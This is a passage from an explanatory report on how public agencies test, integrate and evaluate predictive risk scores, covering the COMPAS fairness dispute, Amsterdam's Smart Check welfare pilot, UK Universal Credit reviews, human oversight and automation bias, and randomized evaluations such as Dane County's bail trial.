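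The agency can use the same local cases to compare the model with the best simple rule it has found. Suppose staff can check 300 claims. The model's top 300 contain 84 errors, while a rule based on recent changes of job and address finds 78. Chance could easily explain a gap of six, so the model has failed the test unless a larger one shows a clear advantage.

A simple rule needs the same scrutiny as a predictive model. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a rule-based risk profile that DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used from 2012 to 2023 when selecting students for checks. The rules were simple enough for anyone to read, but they contributed to indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral criterion puts one group at a disadvantage.

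### Errors by group

To find out whether a model treats groups differently, the agency computes the model's error rates separately for each group. There are several kinds of error rate, and one can be higher for the first group while another is higher for the second.

In the best-known dispute about this, Angwin, Larson and two colleagues published a 2016 investigation that found COMPAS biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been rated higher risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Both sides measured reoffending by new arrests, and both claims could be true.

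The reason is arithmetic. For any group:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × base rate / (1 − base rate)

If a model has the same precision and recall in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ. The table shows this for two invented groups of 1,000 people each, with precision and recall both at 60%.

| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 30% base rate |
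|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The tool's defenders can say that a flag means the same thing in both groups, since 60% of flagged people in each group reoffend. If that percentage differed between the groups, a judge would have to take a defendant's race into account to read the flag correctly. Critics can reply that someone who would never reoffend has a 40% chance of being flagged in the first group, compared with 17% in the second, only because other people in the first group reoffend more often.

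A court could raise the cut-off for the first group until its false positive rate also fell to 17%. Recall there might then drop to 40%, so the model would flag 200 of the 500 people who reoffend and about 85 of the 500 who don't. Precision would rise to 70%, so flags would no longer be equally reliable in both groups. The court would also treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no false positives.

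The base rates may be wrong. If arrests partly reflect where the police patrol, equal precision in predicting arrests won't mean equal precision in predicting crimes. An agency should look for evidence of this problem before it treats the conflict as a matter of values alone.

An agency should choose which rate to compare based on what a flag leads to. It should compare false positive rates when a flag leads to an investigation, and recall when it leads to an offer of help, because then the people to worry about are those who needed help and weren't flagged.

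Some agencies don't record nationality or ethnicity, which makes these comparisons difficult. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* offers a partial solution, a bias detection method that doesn't need demographic data. A person still has to explain any unusual pattern, because the pattern alone doesn't show whether it amounts to discrimination.

### Running silently beside current practice

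In a silent run, the model scores new cases as they arrive, but staff don't see the scores and work as before. Suppose the model and the staff each pick 300 of 4,000 applications to investigate, and 120 are on both lists. The agency then investigates the 180 that only the model picked and the 180 that only staff picked. If the first group contains 63 errors and the second 45, the model would have found 18 more errors with the same number of investigations. The agency can also investigate a random sample of applications on neither list to estimate how many errors both missed.

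The model fails if it flags far more cases than expected, or if the cases it selects contain fewer errors than those staff select. In child protection, the agency must also decide beforehand what to do if the silent model gives a child an alarming score, because ignoring the score could be dangerous but acting on it ends the silent test for that case.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran more of these tests than most governments, and published enough information for outsiders to repeat some of them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the reporters' own analysis.

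When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. In more than half of these investigations, they find no wrongdoing. In 2019, as the national childcare benefits scandal was coming to light, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. It wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

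The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which lets staff see how each fact contributed to a score. It used 15 facts, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. A score above 0.56 led to an investigation.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so it had a selective labels problem. Investigators had marked more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the marking was open to interpretation. A model trained on such data will give ordinary applicants scores that are too high. If half the training cases but only 7% of real applications merited investigation, and nothing else differed, an applicant who scored 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of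 meriting investigation.

The city then had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
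| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants merited investigation, and because these rates differ, the measures were bound to conflict as they did for COMPAS.

Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This is a reasonable aim, but the measure can be low even when the model flags every innocent person in a group. If 90 out of 100 people in a group had made errors and the model flagged everyone, only 10% of the group would be wrongly flagged.

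For its first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

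To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training cases. Among cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among the other cases they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the outcome, so the model was less likely to give high scores to facts associated with a non-Western nationality. On the old applications, the gap in wrongful flags almost vanished. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

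After the correction, the meaning of a flag differed more across nationalities, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The mathematics only rules out equality on all the measures at once, and a more accurate model might improve on several, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one measure will always increase it by another. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, pointed out that the test could also miss unfair treatment of migrant women by a model that treats migrants fairly on average.

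Welfare recipients had objections that reweighting could not address. The city's Participation Council, which represents them, got the city to drop age and several other variables, but still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### What happened in the pilot

The city nevertheless tried Smart Check on real applicants in 2023. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. An enforcement officer looked at each flagged application before any full investigation, and a different employee made the final decision.

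According to the joint investigation, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved to be flagged. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which fits the mismatch between the training data and ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but a low cut-off wouldn't explain why the bias changed direction.

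The city's account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is milder. It reports that the final evaluation found the model apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis inconclusive. The two accounts of performance can't both be right, and the pilot's design makes it hard to choose between them. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the two methods could no longer be compared directly. Running the model silently while caseworkers screened the same applications would have allowed that comparison.

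A 22% gap between women and men can still be inconclusive. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be about 18.3%. The difference is 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so chance alone could have produced it. The real numbers may have been different, but a pilot of this size could detect only large gaps.

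In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted to keep testing for about another year, but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. In September 2025, the city still claimed in its register that the model judged applications better than staff, although it listed the model as out of use.

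Stopping was defensible, since the model had shown no clear benefit to weigh against the risk. But as the data scientist Loek Berkers pointed out, stopping also sent applicants back to caseworkers whose own screening had tested as biased. The researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's experience partly supports her view. Its first test caught one bias before it harmed anyone, but the opposite bias appeared only with real applicants.

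Rotterdam did much less testing. It scored welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021, according to the project page *rotterdam risk score*, and investigated those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports found that the inputs included mental health history, relationships and languages spoken. The city told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Using the model and its training data, the reporters found bias against women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers, and published their investigation in 2023. Amsterdam's failure was visible within months because the city had looked for it.

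### Universal Credit reviews in the UK

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will still make every decision about a claim. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's top civil servant, said the DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. The DWP says some selection criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system.

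The Administrative Fairness Lab says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. Big Brother Watch's *Unreliable AI usage by DWP* (2025) also reports bias by age, disability and nationality. Disproportionate flags are a good reason to investigate, but they correspond only to the first row of the Amsterdam table. The DWP would have to publish false positive rates for each group to show whether correct claims from disabled people are reviewed more often than other correct claims. Big Brother Watch's 35% correct match rate is for a different tool, used for disability benefits.

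The lab also says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. IBTimes UK attributes this to the lab's research but doesn't give the period, the sample or the kinds of error counted. If the figure is right, nearly four in five reviewed claimants go through a review that finds no payment error. The figure doesn't show that the new model is inaccurate, because the article doesn't link it to claims that the model chose.

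The 21% success rate of the present reviews doesn't show whether they find errors more often than random checks would. They would do three times as well if 7% of all claims contained an error, but no better if 21% did. Wired-Gov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* gives the official figure for overpayments as 3.3% of benefit spending in 2024-25. That figure doesn't show how many claims contain errors, because it measures money across all benefits, and a few large overpayments can add up to as much as many small ones. The DWP's claim that these reviews have saved £1.7 billion so far doesn't help either, because it leaves out how many people the department reviewed to save that amount.

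The 21% is most useful as a target for the trial. The DWP could let the model choose half of the reviews and the current method the other half, and add a small random sample of claims. It could then publish the share of errors in each of the three groups, broken down by age, disability and nationality, without revealing any of its selection criteria.

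## Fitting the score into the work of judges and caseworkers

Even a model that passes every test only produces scores, and a judge or caseworker has to decide what to do with them. For this reason AI100 prefers the term "integration" to "deployment", which can amount to what researchers it quotes call "context-less dropping in". Screeners at a child-abuse hotline work within the hotline's time limits, supervision and habits, and they have good reason to fear dismissing a report about a child in danger. All of this affects how they respond to a score.

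AI100 states that the most successful predictive systems are carefully integrated ones, but it doesn't compare systems to show this. Its cautionary example is the failure of attempts to use AI in treating COVID-19 patients, which it attributes to difficulty in sharing good data, too few people who knew both medicine and data science, and too much optimism. These causes aren't mainly about staff routines, so the example is weak support for the claim. Studies of what officials do with scores give better evidence.

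### Who decides, and who knows more

Liu and colleagues ask whether a human must keep control of the final decision, and whether that human is likely to have information the model lacks. Different answers to these questions call for different designs.

| | Staff have the same information as the model | Staff have other information |
|---|---|---|
| **A human need not decide** | Let the model decide | Divide the cases between the model and staff |
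| **A human must decide** | Persuade staff to accept sound advice | Help staff judge when to trust the model and when to trust themselves |

Automation will probably do better than staff if they have no information beyond what the model uses and nobody has to approve each decision. In many studies comparing experts with statistical models, the models have generally matched or beaten the experts on average. Both conditions may hold when benefit claims are ranked for checking.

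Sometimes a person must sign the decision for liability reasons but has no information the model lacks. In that case, Liu and colleagues see the task as persuading the person to accept the model's advice, for example with a simple model, figures on its accuracy and practice on cases with known answers. The agency then has somebody to hold responsible, but it shouldn't also count on that person to catch the model's mistakes.

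When staff know more than the model but needn't decide every case, giving them the cases about which the model is least certain can lower accuracy, because staff may be even worse at those. Suppose the model is right about 70% of self-employed claimants and 80% of seasonal workers, while caseworkers are right about 65% and 90%. Accuracy would rise if caseworkers took the seasonal workers but fall if they took the self-employed, even though the model is wrong more often about the self-employed. Methods known as "learning to defer" take into account the expected performance of both the model and the staff.

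Judges and caseworkers usually have to make the decision themselves, and they usually know something about the case that the score doesn't include. In the food-assistance example from the opening section, about 25% of the 650 flagged claims were wrong. Suppose 105 of the flagged claims come from people whose employer always reports wages a month late, and only 5 of those are wrong. A caseworker who knows about the employer can estimate the chance of an error at about 5% and reasonably skip the check.

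The same caseworker could also make the estimate worse. If the model has already raised a claim's score because of a recent change of address, and the caseworker raises it again for the same reason, the address change counts twice. Staff therefore need to know which facts the model uses, even if they never see its formula.

### What staff know that the records leave out

Scholars of public administration call judges, police officers, teachers and social workers "street-level bureaucrats" because they apply general policies to particular people. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) credits Alkhatib and Bernstein with the parallel idea of "street-level algorithms", which highlights the gaps that human discretion must fill. A caseworker can notice that a case is unusual, whereas an algorithm applies the pattern it learned even when the case is unlike any in its training data.

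Local knowledge can also reveal that a whole model is out of date. Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, showed a prototype map of overdose risk to 11 officials from three local health departments in Pennsylvania. The model had learned from the prescription records of more than 5 million patients, at a time when prescription opioids were a main cause of overdose deaths. Since then, fentanyl and mixtures of drugs have caused a growing share of deaths, and prescription records are less likely to capture these. The officials liked the idea of the map but doubted that the model would keep up with the epidemic in their own areas. Because they saw only a prototype, the study doesn't show how they would have used it in daily work.

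Written notes hold more of this knowledge than database fields do, and language models can now read them. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tried this with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried about keeping some families involved for too long. They used Llama 3.1, which could run locally and so protect confidential notes, to find passages about a family's progress towards its agreed goals. The tools could help to signal progress or departures from the plan, but they missed developments that take social work training to recognise, and caseworkers most wanted help with those. A newer model might read the notes better, but it still couldn't use observations that nobody wrote down.

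An agency shouldn't assume that its staff know something useful that the records don't show. Liu and colleagues describe a test by Alur and co-authors that checks whether human predictions contain information about the outcome beyond the recorded facts. For instance, an employment office could take 400 jobseekers with almost identical records, 40% of whom remained out of work, and compare the 200 whom caseworkers had expected to remain out of work with the other 200. If 52% of the first group remained out of work, compared with 28% of the second, the caseworkers had noticed something the records didn't show. If the figure was 40% in both groups, the caseworkers' predictions added nothing to the records.

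### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and so examine the case less carefully. It can cause errors of omission, as when a screener closes a worrying report because no alert appeared. It can also cause errors of commission, as when a benefits officer stops a payment because of a high score, despite having payslips that prove the claim is correct.

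*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research on how people use algorithmic advice. Experts are also susceptible to automation bias, which persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate.

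American judges often make the opposite mistake. Evidence from several jurisdictions shows that they frequently override release recommendations and order detention. One likely reason is that people hear about released defendants who commit crimes but can't tell which detained defendants would have caused no trouble.

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person's group. An overall adherence rate can hide it. For example, judges who follow 80% of release recommendations may follow 90% of those for white defendants and 70% of those for an equal number of Black defendants. Green cites work by Albright, by Cowgill, and by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Selective adherence would produce this pattern, but judges may also have responded to other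 differences between the cases. In experiments by Green and Chen, people also showed racial bias in how they used algorithmic advice.

### Kentucky's judges and Switzerland's caseworkers

Albright's study concerns a Kentucky law, House Bill 463, that took effect on June 8, 2011. It required judges to take more account of a pretrial assessment that rated defendants as low, moderate or high risk. By default, judges were to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants on a non-financial bond, and they had to give a reason for doing otherwise.

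Using court records from 2009 to 2013, Albright found that the share of defendants who received non-financial bonds jumped when the law took effect. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the difference between Black and white defendants had been negligible before the law, but the short-term increase afterwards was larger for white defendants, by 30% among low-risk cases and 62% among moderate-risk cases. For example, if the share had risen by 10 percentage points for low-risk Black defendants, it would have risen by 13 for low-risk white defendants.

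Black defendants' gain was still 25% smaller when Albright allowed for differences between judges over time, so the gap arose not only because Black defendants appeared more often before judges who resisted the law. This suggests that the discretion to depart from a uniform default helped create a racial gap. The comparison can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the default, because the law introduced both requirements at once.

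Swiss caseworkers reacted less in the employment pilot mentioned earlier. Behncke and co-authors chose at random which caseworkers could see the suggested programmes, and those who saw them largely ignored them. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, also decided much as before when they were shown risk scores in an experiment. These results don't show that the predictions were bad, since even perfect advice changes nothing if nobody follows it. To learn why, an agency would have to ask its caseworkers whether they distrusted the estimates, knew something better or had no free places on the suggested course.

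### When the score appears, and with what

Staff can see the score before or after they form a view of the case. Showing it first saves time but encourages them to look for reasons to agree. Green considers it promising to ask for a preliminary decision before revealing the algorithm's suggestion, and studies have found that this can improve the decisions people make with the algorithm. It also gives the agency a record of what staff would have decided alone. It takes longer, so a hotline might do it only for a sample of calls or for the most serious ones.

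The agency also has to choose whether the tool gives a recommendation, such as "release", or only a score or a summary of relevant facts. Green suggests studying tools that support a decision without recommending one. But even a score alone can change how people weigh the considerations in a decision. In experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw risk assessments gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations. For example, a judge may think less about whether a defendant would lose their job if jailed, because the screen shows no number for that.

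Studies in Green's review found that explanations didn't help people make better use of predictions, and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. In one study, making a model more transparent made people less able to notice and correct its errors. Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about simple models and explanations, partly because people may accept advice more readily when they understand its source. The two views are compatible, because an explanation that makes staff more willing to agree helps when the advice is sound and does harm when it isn't. An agency should therefore test whether people who see the explanation reject more of the wrong scores.

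### The price and value of an override

Overriding the score is easy if the official only has to click a different box, and harder if it requires a written reason or a supervisor's approval. A stricter rule discourages careless overrides, but it also discourages good ones, especially at the end of a long shift. A rule can also favour one outcome by requiring reasons in only one direction. Kentucky asked judges for a reason when they were stricter than the default. Requiring a reason only for leniency would push judges towards detention.

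To choose a rule, the agency needs to know whether overrides improve decisions. Suppose a tool recommends release for 1,000 defendants, 10% of whom would miss court if released. Judges override the recommendation for 200 and release the other 800.

| Missed court dates among the 800 released | Would have missed court among the 200 detained | What the overrides achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) | No better than detaining 200 at random |
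| 56 (7%) | 44 (22%) | Picked people with over twice the average risk |

Even in the second row, the judges detained 156 people who would have come to court. The calculation also requires the 10% figure, which the court can estimate only by comparing lenient and strict judges, as researchers do when they test bail models.

A supervisor can compare outcomes over many similar overrides, but shouldn't judge a single override by how the case turned out. If a caseworker skips a check because the claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, the decision may have been reasonable even if the claim turns out to be wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that measures of reliance based on hindsight can mislead for this reason.

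### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses one of the most debated predictive systems in child protection. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the likelihood that the child will be removed from home within two years. Child welfare workers see the estimate when they decide whether to investigate.

Removal is a proxy for harm, because it also depends on what caseworkers and courts do. A screener usually wants to know something else, such as whether the child is safe tonight. Sivaraman and colleagues cite research at agencies whose scores predict removal. Workers there knew that the scores didn't measure risk as they understood it, and compensated for this.

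The county relies heavily on such judgment to defend the tool. In documents from 2019 that Green quotes, it stresses that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions" and says the tool has few, if any, unintended harmful effects because workers are willing to use their discretion. The county also trains staff and requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for an override. An evaluation by De-Arteaga and co-authors found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors, which gives the county some support. This is one of the more encouraging findings about overrides in public agencies.

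Whether discretion also makes the system fairer depends on which recommendations staff reject. Moon and colleagues cite audits of child welfare models that found protected attributes and racially biased features among the inputs, so a tool could recommend too many investigations of Black families. The table shows two hypothetical responses from screeners. Both cases have 1,000 reports about each group and 140 overrides.

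| | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's recommendations | 400 | 300 | 10 points |
| Screeners drop 100 Black and 40 white cases | 300 | 260 | 4 points |
| Screeners drop 40 Black and 100 white cases | 360 | 200 | 16 points |

A count of overrides can't distinguish the second row from the third. A smaller gap isn't enough to show success either, because some of the children whose cases the screeners dropped may have needed help. The county would have to check how many of those children came back to its attention and compare the groups. It would also need to know the gap before it adopted the tool, since screeners can narrow the gap in the tool's recommendations and still leave a wider one than they would have produced without the tool.

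### Changing the inputs to change the score

Staff who can't easily reject a score may change the inputs used to calculate it. *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2022) describes an ethnographic study of why caseworkers at a child welfare agency in Milwaukee trusted or distrusted the algorithms they used, and how they worked around them. As Liu and colleagues describe the findings, caseworkers manipulated inputs to get the outcome they wanted or to manage conflict, because they had no other way to regain control in a system that limited their discretion.

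A caseworker might, for example, rate a teenager's behaviour as "severe" instead of "moderate" because only the higher score leads to extra support. This may help the teenager, but the agency's records then show the caseworker agreeing with the tool, and they contain a false description of the teenager that other officials may later believe. If developers retrain the tool on these records, it learns from the altered entries.

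An agency can look for staff altering inputs to get the score they want by logging every input that staff change after they first see the score, and by checking whether unusually many cases fall just on the favourable side of a cut-off. Punishing caseworkers would probably teach them to enter the answer that produces the score they want the first time. Staff have less reason to alter the facts if they can easily override the score, which is an argument against making override rules too strict.

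### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Staff often have to do extra work before anyone can use a score. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes this work for Sepsis Watch, which Duke University's hospital introduced in its emergency department. A previous warning system there had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of the notifications. The Sepsis Watch team therefore decided that nurses from the hospital's rapid response team would screen the alerts, and that emergency physicians would not see the model's output directly.

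The work went like this:

1. The model calculated a risk score for each patient every hour. A score above 60% put the patient's card on the nurse's iPad in red, and a patient who already met the criteria for sepsis appeared in black.
2. The nurse telephoned the emergency physician responsible for each such patient.
3. If the physician decided against treatment for sepsis, the nurse moved the card to a list of screened patients. If the physician decided to treat, the nurse followed the patient on the iPad until the recommended treatment was complete.

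At the 60% cut-off, only 20% of the high-risk alerts were for patients who were developing sepsis, so a nurse probably could not safely read a score of 60% as a 60% probability. A physician who gets about four unnecessary calls for every useful one may well grow impatient, and the nurse has to deal with that.

The nurses soon added a step that the designers had not planned, reading the patient's full record before calling the physician so that they could present the whole case and answer questions. Sendak and colleagues also describe the emotional labour of these conversations. Over time, the nurses became skilled at assessing sepsis from a distance, although they normally examined patients in person. The researchers found that staff may have trusted the model too much early on and adjusted later.

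Much of the other work would not appear in a software budget either. The project took two and a half years, including a three-month silent run. For six months, the team joined weekly calls with the hospital's IT staff and the supplier of its records system. The team also trained nurses one by one during shifts, and the hospital created a full-time post to work with frontline staff. A committee met every month to hear complaints and change the workflow. Even so, in the first few weeks, many emergency physicians received calls about a tool they had never heard of.

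The model was a neural network too complex for the team to explain individual scores. Instead, the team gave staff a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on drug labels, which listed the model's accuracy, its proper uses and the settings in which nobody had tested it. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinicians can work with a score nobody can explain, provided that someone connects it to a decision that they can justify. Some caution is warranted because they built the system, although an independently funded anthropologist carried out interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Their account shows how a hospital got staff to use a model, but it doesn't establish that patients did better.

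### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Duke spent years preparing people to work with one model. Many governments instead rely on rules requiring human involvement. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that such rules depend on people catching an algorithm's errors, which most of the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one. A rule that requires this check therefore makes a flawed system look safe enough to use without protecting anyone from its errors.

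Human oversight can also shift blame from a system to the people using it. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the officers' investigation. But the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and police leadership had chosen to use it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits.

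Green finds the same contradiction in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to justify that influence.

This is a strong argument against treating a human signature as a safeguard, but it is a weaker argument against human oversight in general, for several reasons.

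Whether judges' overrides do harm depends on the comparison. Suppose judges alone decide 60% of cases correctly, an algorithm alone would decide 70% correctly, and judges who see its advice decide 66% correctly. Their overrides do harm compared with the algorithm alone, but the public is still better off than with judges alone. Green acknowledges that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, even though they usually override it at the wrong times.

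Green says that an agency that wants frequent overrides of an algorithm should improve it or stop using it. That makes sense if the algorithm ignores something the agency could record, but less sense if the missing information is rare or local, such as one employer's late wage reports. The Allegheny evaluation also shows that staff can sometimes catch errors, as Green notes.

A defender of human oversight could add that people want an official to hear them, whether or not this improves accuracy. Green would answer that the official must then have real power over the result and must not be blamed for choices made higher up.

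Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which wouldn't remove people from decisions. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This moves responsibility to the people who choose the system, but it will add delay and cost, and the public review could become a formality, as a caseworker's signature can.

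An agency could act on the demand for evidence without adopting the rest of the proposal. It could give its staff 100 old cases with known outcomes, including 10 in which the score points to the wrong decision. Suppose the staff overturn 6 of the 10 wrong scores but also 18 of the 90 sound ones. They would catch most of the errors but make only 78 correct decisions, compared with 90 if they had followed every score.

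## Measuring whether outcomes improved

Suppose a court has tested a model on later local cases, trained its judges to use the scores, and found that the scores predict missed court dates well. It still doesn't know whether more defendants will turn up. For that to happen, the scores have to change some of the judges' decisions, and the changed decisions have to change what defendants do. If the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, then:

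change in the outcome rate = share of cases in which the score changes the decision × average effect of those changes

Suppose 20% of defendants miss a court date. If the score changes the decision in 10% of cases, and those changes lower the chance of a missed date by 20 percentage points on average, the overall rate falls by 2 points, to 18%. If judges ignore the score, or if their changed decisions don't affect attendance, the rate stays at 20% however accurate the model is.

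### Four ways to estimate the effect

To estimate the effect, an agency has to compare cases with the score to cases without it. The table lists four ways to do this, from the strongest and most expensive to the weakest and cheapest.

| Design | What the agency compares | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Random provision | Cases in which chance decides whether staff see the score | Seeing the score in one case doesn't affect other cases |
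| Staggered introduction | Offices that have started using the score and offices that haven't yet | Without the score, outcomes would have changed equally in both |
| Cut-off comparison | People just above and just below the cut-off | They are alike apart from what the cut-off triggers, and nobody adjusts scores to cross it |
| Before and after | The same agency before and after adoption | Nothing else that affects the outcome changed |

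An agency can randomise whether the decision-maker sees the score even where the law requires a human decision, because a person still decides every case. Such a trial takes years, though, and someone has to keep the scores hidden in half of the cases.

Suppose some courts start using a predictive system before others. Missed court dates fall from 20% to 16% in the courts that start first, and from 20% to 18% in the others over the same months. Subtracting the 2-point drop in the other courts from the 4-point drop in the first courts gives an estimated effect of 2 percentage points. This estimate is wrong if the first courts volunteered because they were already improving, so it is better to choose the order by lottery.

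A cut-off comparison needs only existing records. A school that offers tutoring to pupils with a dropout score of at least 70 can compare those who scored 70 to 72 with those who scored 67 to 69. The result applies only to pupils near the cut-off and may not hold for a pupil who scored 95. The comparison fails if staff change inputs to move people across the cut-off, as caseworkers in Milwaukee did to get the outcomes they wanted.

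Before-and-after comparisons are easy to make, but they are hard to interpret when other reforms happen at the same time. New Jersey introduced an algorithmic risk assessment in 2017, and Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%. But they warn that the effects of such tools are difficult to separate from those of wider reforms in prosecution. *New data Ohio validates PSA impact*, published by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the Public Safety Assessment's development, claims "a substantial impact" for the tool after comparing release rates in Lucas County, Ohio, before and after January 2015. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* more cautiously presents its results for Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, as effects of the tool together with related policy changes. That county had already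 been using another risk assessment, so its results don't show what happens when a court starts using risk scores for the first time.

### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the same tool from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 by randomly varying whether the judge received its output. Soon after an arrest, the judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, a written promise to return, or to require cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. If the last digit was even, the judge received a printout with the risk scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them. Only the clerk knew the next number, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into one group.

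Their early results cover 1,891 people. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Judge didn't see the scores (943 people) | Judge saw the scores (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Chance could easily explain all four differences. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

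Showing the judge the scores changed who got a signature bond, but not how many people did. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, which the court had calculated for everyone. The decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 76% when the judge had. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group because the changes in the two directions cancelled out, so the totals alone would suggest that the scores had no effect.

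To find out whether these changes were improvements, the researchers counted two kinds of wrong decision: a signature bond for someone who then commits a crime, and cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. The court can't observe the second kind because of the selective labels problem. But random assignment makes the two groups alike, so about the same share of each would have committed no crime on a signature bond. If more of these people got signature bonds in one group than in the other, fewer of them must have got unnecessary cash bail.

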